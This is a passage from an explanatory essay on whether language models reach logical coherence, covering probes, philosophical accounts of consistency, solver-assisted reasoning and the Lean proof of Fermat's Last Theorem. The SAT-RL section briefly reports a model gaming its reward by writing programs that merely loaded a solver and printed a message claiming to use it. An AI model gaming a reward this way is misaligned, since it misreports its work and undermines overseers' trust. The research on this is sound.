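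They conclude that many of the failures are contradictions between answers rather than isolated errors. The measure can't really establish this, because a single answer that conflicts with the case file makes the whole set inconsistent. The score therefore mixes ordinary mistakes with contradictions between answers, like the one in the example about Ana. When the model worked without the solver, it also never saw its other answers, so the baseline tests whether separate judgements happen to be consistent.

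### Incoherent stories

Apart from Yoon and colleagues' work on activations, these studies rely only on a model's answers as evidence of what it has registered. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026), presented in March at the computational linguistics conference EACL, compared answers and activations directly. It used 25 pairs of short stories, most of them from psychological research on reading. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger in both stories, but in one she has been a strict vegetarian for ten years and in the other she has never worried about her diet.

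Probes that read the activation at the end of the cheeseburger sentence distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80 to 96 per cent accuracy in six open models. The models' own ratings of each story's coherence did so with only 52 to 77 per cent accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 out of 7 and the incoherent ones 6.61. Llama-3.1-70B's ratings showed the clearest difference, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. Two reasoning models did no better overall, and their answers sometimes criticised harmless details, such as a man exercising before and after his walk.

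The gap has explanations other than a failure to report. The researchers chose where in the story to apply the probes, whereas a rating covers the whole story. By the last word, the probes' accuracy had fallen to between 60 and 82 per cent. A high rating isn't a logical mistake either, because vegetarians do sometimes order cheeseburgers. The story isn't contradictory, although its parts don't support one another.

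The probes might also have detected surprise. To test this, de Langis and colleagues added a passage explaining that a friend had confused Mary with someone else, which makes the cheeseburger consistent with the story. Probes could barely distinguish these repaired stories from the incoherent ones (41 to 64 per cent), and the researchers conclude that the models don't represent coherence robustly. But the probes couldn't distinguish the repaired stories from the coherent ones either (43 to 54 per cent), which should have been easy if the activations registered only that a cheeseburger was unexpected after so much talk of vegetables. The control used too few stories to settle whether the probes detected surprise.

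### Four explanations of inconsistency

To call two answers contradictory, we have to read them as making claims. Someone who thinks that models have no propositions can accept this and say that only the reader supplies the claims. On that view a model contradicts itself because nothing inside it could keep its answers in line. At least three other explanations predict contradictions as well, so the contradictions alone can't choose between them. The explanations differ in what else they predict:

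| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| **No representation.** No state of the model carries what the sentences say. | Activations carry no trace of the right answer once superficial cues are removed. Contradictions persist on easy questions, within one conversation and with time to reason. |
| **Wrong readout.** The model represents the claim, but later processing doesn't use it properly. | Probes recover the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. Changing the later processing corrects the answer. |
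| **Limited search.** The model represents each claim but doesn't work out how they bear on one another. | Errors increase with the number of steps needed and become rarer when the model can write steps out. |
| **Different contexts.** Each wording or conversation brings a different part of what the model has learned into play. | Irrelevant changes of context change the answer. Contradictions become rarer when the questions share a context. |

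Limited search could explain many of the SAT results and GPT-5.4's trouble with nested negation, which mostly disappeared when the model could reason first. It doesn't explain the results on questions about "all" and "some", which got much worse with more reasoning. Asking GPT-5.4 in the prompt to think step by step also didn't change its overall consistency.

The best evidence that models have the right representation but read it out wrongly is Yoon and colleagues' intervention, which changed many of the wrong answers by strengthening an effect that was already present. Laubrock's finding that probes could sort negated statements where base models' answers couldn't also supports this explanation, subject to the doubts already raised about what those probes detected. The story experiment adds weaker support. Fine-tuning that quickly repairs a failure is ambiguous evidence, because it may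 teach the model to use a representation it already has or give it a new one.

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how context affects answers by putting an irrelevant sentence before a question. For example, a sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace might follow a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They sampled 30 answers with and without such additions from each of 16 models. The added context shifted the answers, and those that shifted less were more often correct. On simple arithmetic problems, a stability score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 92 per cent of the time. On high-school statistics, it did so only 60 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. So context has the most influence where a model is unsure, at least on some subjects, as one would expect if the unstable answers are partly guesses.

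The reversal curse also depends on context, since models that can't reverse a stored fact can reverse one given in the prompt. But a model trained on "A is B" may have nothing stored that leads from B to A. In that case the first explanation is right, but only about that fact in that direction. The failure doesn't show that the model represents no propositions, any more than forgetting a name shows that a person has no beliefs.

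The first explanation is more plausible for TinyLlama, which said "yes" so indiscriminately that its answers give no reason to think it understood the questions. There is some evidence of understanding in the other two models. GPT-5.4 answered every form of the question correctly in more than four-fifths of the families, and "not" had a measurable effect on Gemma 3 12B even when its answer was wrong. To support the first explanation for capable models, researchers would need to find contradictions on simple matters that persist when the model can reason and sees the questions in a shared context. They would also need a well-controlled search of the activations that finds nothing. None of these studies combines those tests on one model.

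### Inconsistency in people

People are inconsistent too, but we still say they have beliefs. David Lewis wrote in 1982 that he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Any two of these could be true, but not all three, as with the three statements about Ana. Lewis explained that his beliefs were divided into fragments that guided him in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three.

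This is close to the explanation that models contradict themselves because the contexts differ. Wu and colleagues likewise describe a model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability, rather than a single coherent view. But once Lewis put the three beliefs together, he revised them and they stayed revised, whereas a chatbot's corrections often don't outlast the conversation.

Models compare less well with people in other cases. People find it harder to recall a sequence backwards than forwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the models' drop from 97 per cent to almost nothing. Gu and Chen write that stacked negations trouble models much more than people, but they tested no people, and many readers would need time to work out the question about cats, which contains three negations.

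Some inconsistency is even reasonable. In 1965 the logician David Makinson described an author who believes every claim in a book but writes in the preface that it no doubt contains mistakes. The claims and the preface can't all be true, yet the author seems right to believe each of them. Suppose the book makes 300 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all of them are true is

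0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so the admission in the preface has a probability of about 0.95. Every one of the 301 statements is very likely to be true, and the author's degrees of belief are perfectly coherent.

How far this excuses a model depends on how many answers it takes to produce the conflict. The probabilities of n statements that cannot all be true total at most n − 1, the limit used earlier to test a probe's readings. If the statements are equally probable, each therefore has a probability p of at most

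p ≤ 1 − 1/n

If 301 statements are jointly inconsistent, they can all still have a probability as high as 0.997. With three statements, as in Lewis's case, the limit is two-thirds, and with two it is a half. A model that has answered thousands of questions about the world can therefore reasonably assign a high probability to each answer and also to some of them being wrong. This doesn't justify answering both that cats are mammals and that they are not, since at least one of those answers has a probability of no more than a half. It also does little to justify inconsistent answers about the case files. Each set contains about five answers, and the file determines whether each statement is entailed, contradicted or unknown, so a careful enough reader could be nearly certain of all of them.

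## Whether models can reach coherence, alone or with a checker

A model that contradicts itself has fallen short of coherence on that occasion. In *Language Without Propositions*, Mácha goes further and argues that current models can't reach coherence at all. Like most philosophers, he thinks coherence isn't enough for truth, but he says that models would fail even if it were. His argument has four steps:

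1. Coherence is logical compatibility among propositions.
2. To reach it, a system has to represent propositions and assess whether they are compatible.
3. Language models don't represent propositions.
4. Language models therefore can't reach coherence, and the coherence their output seems to have is only coherence among tokens.

Step 1 leaves out mutual support, so it describes what is more often called consistency. This doesn't weaken the argument, because a system that can't reach consistency can't reach coherence either. The experiments on binding already count against step 3, at least for simple statements in a short text. Step 2 would be doubtful even if step 3 were true.

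### Being coherent and assessing coherence

True statements are always consistent with one another, so a model that answered every question correctly would be consistent even if it never checked one answer against another. Similarly, ten accurate thermometers in the same room agree because they all respond to the same temperature, even though their readings are never compared.

Assessing compatibility doesn't require understanding either. A SAT solver does it by manipulating symbols, as the program with the red light did. In a sense the solver has only tokens, so having only tokens doesn't by itself prevent a system from assessing compatibility. But the solver can't translate "Ana or Ben is at work" into "x or y". Someone has to do that first, and a grasp of what sentences say seems to matter for that step.

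Mácha presumably means a looser kind of coherence, in which words go together as they usually do in the training text. "Ana is in Paris" and "Ana is not in Paris" go together very well in this sense. A system with only this kind of coherence couldn't tell a compatible set of statements from an incompatible one that differed by a single "not". Zhang and colleagues' matched pairs tested almost exactly this ability, and GPT-5 did well enough that it must have been tracking more than which words go together.

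The argument is more convincing as a point about reliability. If a model's answers agree only because each happens to be right, they may stop agreeing as soon as it gets some wrong, and it will have no way to detect the inconsistency. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, similarly distinguishes producing a coherent text from relying on the coherence of the facts to decide what to write, and a model could do the first without the second.

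### What coherence would be worth

On a coherence theory of truth, a belief is true because it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. Bertrand Russell objected that a novel can be consistent and still be false. Two consistent novels could also contradict each other, with Ana spending the whole summer in Rome in one and in Paris in the other. If belonging to a coherent story made a claim true, both claims about her summer would be true. A defender can reply that the right system is the one that includes what people observe, but that gives observations a special status that doesn't come from fitting with other beliefs.

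A coherence theory of justification makes a weaker claim, that people have good reason to believe something when it fits with the rest of what they believe. Russell's example doesn't refute this, because a justified belief can be false. But the example does suggest that, under this theory, someone whose beliefs all came from one novel could be justified in believing the novel, which seems wrong. According to Mácha, even Davidson, who was sympathetic to this sort of view, conceded that a coherent set of beliefs also needs contact with the world. The philosopher Susan Haack developed a theory that combines the two.

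Agreement is better evidence when it comes from independent sources. If two strangers separately report seeing Ana at the Colosseum, each report makes the other more credible, but the agreement adds nothing if one stranger is only repeating the other. Web pages often copy one another, so a claim can fit well with a model's training text and still have very little evidence to support it.

### Whether models ought to be coherent

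Standards of rationality don't apply to some things, such as toasters. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether they apply to language models, so that incoherence would be a fault in a model.

Their answer depends on how the model was trained. They assume that models have states that represent the world and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A false belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are a chef. They argue that an internal state of a base model serves its function if it helps predict the training text. A false but simple picture of the world might do that well, so being false isn't in itself a defect. Being incoherent isn't either, because the text, unlike the world people learn from, contains many contradictions, and a model that learned it faithfully would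 reproduce them.

Post-training can change this by rewarding truthful answers. A state can be a belief if its function is to be true, and contradictory beliefs can't all fulfill that function. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers selected for its truth, could have the same effect.

They also propose a way to measure a model's degree of belief in a claim. They ask the model whether the claim is true and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

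degree of belief = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Suppose the question is whether Ana is in Rome, and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and its equivalents, 0.2 to "no" and its equivalents, and 0.2 to evasive replies such as "I don't know". Leaving out the evasive replies, its degree of belief that Ana is in Rome is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This removes the shortfall that Asher and Bhar's proof relied on, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's degree of belief in the negation will be 0.25. If it isn't, Hofweber and colleagues would say that the model still has degrees of belief, but incoherent ones.

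Their reason for calling this a fault comes from a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce. To score a set of beliefs for accuracy, give each true statement the value 1 and each false one the value 0, then add up the squared distances between these values and the degrees of belief. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Ana is in Rome" and 0.5 to "Ana is not in Rome", and another gives 0.6 and 0.4:

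| Degrees of belief | Score if Ana is in Rome | Score if she is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second model is more accurate wherever Ana is. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of degrees of belief, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts are. So if a system is meant to be accurate, there is a reason to make it coherent even when it can't find out what is true.

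Whether a given assistant meets this standard is harder to establish, because it has had both kinds of training. When it contradicts itself, it may have reasoned badly or accurately learned incoherent text. To separate these explanations, Hofweber and colleagues trained a new model on partly artificial text whose incoherence they could measure. They report that the model's probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in the text, and they think this largely supports the idea that norms of rationality affect models. But a model that was only learning its data would also track that incoherence, and by their own argument the norms don't apply to a model that has only learned from incoherent text.

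If Mácha were right that models represent no propositions, they would have no beliefs for the norms to apply to. The account therefore explains why it would be reasonable to demand coherence of an assistant, but not whether an assistant can achieve it.

### Where truths support one another

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has suggested that models can overcome errors in their training text because true things are connected, while lies don't fit in with everything else. According to Queloz, this assumes that the truth is systematic, meaning that truths are consistent and also give reasons for one another.

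He illustrates the benefit with an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A grid of three rows and three columns has an x in one square. Someone who knows that the x isn't in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row can work out, without being told, that it isn't in the right-hand column. A model could fill gaps in its training text in the same way. It could also correct errors, as a detective does when a lie told by several witnesses eventually conflicts with something the detective has confirmed.

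Connections can also spread errors. If P and Q are both true, so is "P or not Q". Someone who accepts that sentence and then mistakenly comes to believe not-P has to conclude not-Q, and so gives up a second truth. Logic alone gives them no reason to give up not-P instead. Queloz suggests giving extra weight to reliable sources, which again relies on something other than fit.

In ethics, Queloz thinks, models may not have this help. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is mistaken. But philosophers such as Bernard Williams have held that two conflicting ethical beliefs may both be right, because there are many distinct values and no common scale for weighing them. For example, it may be true both that you ought to tell a friend the truth about his singing and that you ought to spare his feelings, even though you can't do both. Kantians and utilitarians disagree with this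 view, but if Williams was right, a model that organized its ethical views into a single system would lose some truths.

It is less clear that these truths are logically incompatible. The three statements about the friend contradict one another only if we also assume that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. Someone who shares Williams's view can reject one of these assumptions. Ethics might then be consistent but still contain fewer truths that support one another. A model could therefore infer less from what it already had, which is enough for Queloz's main point.

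### Coherence as the best compromise

Conflicting evidence often makes it impossible to keep every claim and every connection between claims. The philosopher Paul Thagard treats coherence as the problem of finding the best compromise. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) describes a method that links each pair of related claims. The link is positive if the claims fit together and negative if they conflict, and its weight represents how strongly they do so. The task is to divide the claims into those to accept and those to reject. A division satisfies a positive link if it puts both claims on the same side, and a negative link if it separates them. The best division satisfies links with the greatest total weight.

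Take three claims:

- A: Ana spent all of Monday in Rome.
- B: Ana came home on Tuesday with a box of Italian pastries.
- C: Ana spent all of Monday in Paris.

A and B fit together well, so their link has a weight of 3. B and C fit together less well, since Paris has Italian bakeries too, and their link has a weight of 1. A and C conflict, with a weight of 5. There are four ways to divide the claims:

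| One side | Other side | Links satisfied | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | C | A–B and A–C | 8 |
| B, C | A | B–C and A–C | 6 |
| A, B, C | none | A–B and B–C | 4 |
| A, C | B | none | 0 |

No division satisfies all three links, so none reaches the maximum total of 9. The best one puts A and B together and C on its own, but its total is the same whether we accept A and B or accept C. To choose between them, people who use the method usually give priority to observations, such as the box of pastries on the table. Russell's objection therefore applies here too, and they answer it by adding something from outside the system.

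Links between pairs of claims also miss some conflicts. The three earlier statements about Ana, Paris and Rome would have no negative links between them, so the method could accept all three. Huntsman and Thomas describe an extension that can relate more than two claims at once.

People have nearly always built these graphs by hand. Huntsman and Thomas tested whether language models could build them from text. They generated 76 graphs with 5 to 23 claims each and produced matching sentences, such as "The living room is hot" and "The living room is cold and the kitchen is cold". Two claims had a negative link if they conflicted about a room, a positive link if they mentioned the same room without conflicting, and no link if they had no room in common. Each model had to reconstruct the graph from a single prompt.

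The nine models dated from 2024 and early 2025. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 on sparse graphs, which typically had a fifth of the possible links, and 0.69 on dense ones, which had nearly three-quarters. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, scored 0.92 and 0.62. The measure, micro F1, normally counts every pair equally, so a program that reported no links would score about 0.80 on a typical sparse graph but only about 0.27 on a typical dense one. The dense-graph scores, though lower, are therefore better evidence that the models could recognise the links.

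The positive links in this test don't represent support. "The living room is hot" and "The living room is bright" are positively linked, although neither is a reason to believe the other. The experiment therefore measures whether a model can detect simple conflicts and shared subjects, which is less than coherence requires. Huntsman and Thomas conclude that it is now feasible to implement a coherence theory of truth on a computer, with established facts built in to tie it to the world. Testing that conclusion would require ordinary claims that support each other to different degrees.

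### Answers that settle down

A model might also become more coherent just by continuing to answer. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, June 2026) examines how a model behaves when it answers the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each answer added to the text it reads before giving the next.

The condition tested concerns how beliefs should change over time. If you expect to be more confident tomorrow, without expecting any particular evidence, you ought to be more confident now. Likewise, a model's present probability for an answer should equal the average of its later probabilities, weighted by how likely each sequence of answers is. Otherwise its beliefs drift in a predictable direction.

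Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, did not meet this condition at first. In one example from a set of common-sense questions, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers began the sequence with a few answers the model had given to the question in the ordinary way. Fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones reduced it further.

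Stabilising the model's answers didn't make them more accurate. On the common-sense questions, the answer that long sequences favoured was right only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent when the model answered directly. Starting with five ordinary answers brought the figure back to 78 per cent. Kim and colleagues say that their method stabilises beliefs whether or not they are correct.

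A model can also meet the condition without reasoning well. Suppose it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6, picks an answer at random, and then repeats that answer for ever. Its later probability for "Paris" will be 1 if it picked "Paris" and 0 if it didn't, and the average is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

so it passes perfectly, although it has merely stuck to a guess. The test also concerns one question at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between the answers to different questions.

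### Leaving the search to a solver

If models often fail at compatibility because they can't complete the search, one solution is to give the search to a program that can. Adding a logic solver helped a great deal in Salla and colleagues' experiment on related answers about one case. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) describes a way to train models to use solvers. The model receives a story with a list of constraints, writes a program that passes them to a solver as a formula, and uses the result to determine whether the constraints can all hold.

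They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, first on worked examples and then by trial and error. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost slightly more than 1 point, so guessing didn't pay. The model earned another point if its formula was logically equivalent to the one behind the story. Two formulas F and G are equivalent if

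(F and not G) or (G and not F)

can't be true, and a solver can check this.

After training, the model got 97.2 per cent of new puzzles of the same kind right, compared with 93.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 92.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna, neither of which had this training. Sun and Meel also left out parts of the training to see what each contributed. These are the results, in percentages:

| Training | Right answers | Equivalent formulas |
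|---|---|---|
| Full method | 97.2 | 94.0 |
| No reward for an equivalent formula | 91.2 | 80.6 |
| No worked examples | 54.9 | 48.1 |

Without the reward for an equivalent formula, the model must have given a right answer with a wrong formula on more than a tenth of the puzzles. This can happen by luck when the only answers are "yes" and "no". The model also learned to collect a small reward for using a solver by writing programs that loaded the solver and printed a message saying so. So a right answer from a system with a solver doesn't show that the solver worked on the right problem.

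In a system like this, the solver deserves most of the credit for finding conflicts, but the formula the model writes matters more for the dispute about propositions. To write an equivalent formula, the model has to get the "not"s and "or"s right and attach each to the correct claim, and it did so for 94 per cent of the puzzles. It had some help from a key showing what each symbol stood for in the story. It had also trained on many stories of the same kind, so some of its success may come from learning their standard phrases. On a varied set of other puzzles, the training raised its score from 33.9 to 59.9 per cent, so part of what it learned carries over.

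### Proofs checked by a computer

With a proof checker, the division of labour is almost the reverse, because the author has to find the steps of a proof and the program checks that each one follows from earlier ones. In August 2026, Claude agents used Lean, the best-known proof checker, to produce the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents worked for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses.

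This is a very large coherent set of claims. Every theorem in it follows from three standard axioms and the basic rules of Lean, so if those are consistent, the theorems are all compatible. They also support one another, because the agents used earlier theorems to prove later ones. If Mácha's conclusion is that nothing a model produces can be coherent, this is a counterexample. He could reply that Lean made the set coherent, since it rejected every step that didn't follow. Without Lean, nobody could trust 13 million lines that no person has read. But the agents still had to find the valid steps. A program that wrote steps at random would occasionally pass Lean's check but would never come close to proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

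The agents also made logical judgements before Lean was involved. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent pointed out an error in another's planned proof, which assumed that the denominators in certain series could not grow without limit. The second agent worked through an example in which they did and abandoned its plan. It correctly noted that the statement might still be true, since a claim can be true even when an argument for it fails. Claude chose most of the excerpts, so they illustrate what the agents could do but don't show how often they did it.

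An external record helped the agents keep track of the project and work together, as notes do for people. In early attempts, they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team moved them to a platform that kept a graph of all the statements and their dependencies.

Mathematicians also deserve credit, because the proof follows a simplified version of the one Andrew Wiles published in 1995 and the agents built on a large existing library of checked mathematics. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalise the proof by hand, told Anthropic that the result was an extraordinary achievement. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports his view that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. The agents' main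 achievement was to turn an argument written for experts into statements precise enough for a program to check, and to supply the steps that experts leave out.

### What a checker can't detect

A checker works on the translation it receives, so if the model mistranslates a sentence, a solver will give a correct answer about the wrong claim, and a proof checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

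Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually safe case. Humans wrote the one-line statement of the goal, and a separate program confirmed that it matched the version in the mathematical library. Lean checked the whole proof, from the axioms to that line, so a badly chosen definition in an intermediate theorem couldn't make the final result false. A contract lacks these protections because each clause needs its own translation, and there is usually no official version to compare it with.

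*Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, May 2026) gives an example of a model failing to satisfy a set of rules on its own. Six jobs, J0 to J5, must run one at a time on a machine, in slots numbered 0 to 7. Some jobs must come before others, and each has a preferred deadline. GPT-5.5 working alone put J1 before J2, which the rules forbid. When it wrote a program for a solver instead, the resulting schedule obeyed all the strict rules and missed only J1's deadline, which no schedule could meet.

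Orvalho and colleagues call this schedule optimal, but under the problem's rules a tie should go to the "lexicographically earliest" schedule, which most naturally means the one that starts J0 soonest. The solver's schedule starts J0 in slot 4. Running J5, J0, J3, J4, J2 and J1 in that order from slot 0 starts it in slot 1, obeys the same rules and misses only the same deadline. The translation seems to have omitted the instruction about ties, and the solver's output would not reveal the omission.

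Across all the scheduling problems, GPT-5.5 never found an acceptable answer when it replied directly, but it found one 56 per cent of the time when it planned a translation and used a solver. The solver is exact, so most of the failures with it probably came from the programs GPT-5.5 wrote. With the solver, GPT-5.5 succeeded 92 per cent of the time when there were no preferences to balance and 20 per cent with two of the three kinds of preference.

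A solver can help catch such mistakes by comparing two independent translations. Suppose a contract says that Ana may travel only if Ben does. One model translates this as "if Ana travels, Ben travels" and another as "if Ben travels, Ana travels". Using the equivalence test that Sun and Meel used, a solver can find a case where the translations disagree, such as Ben travelling without Ana, and a person who knows what the contract means can say whether it is allowed. If both models make the same mistake, their translations will agree and the solver won't catch it.
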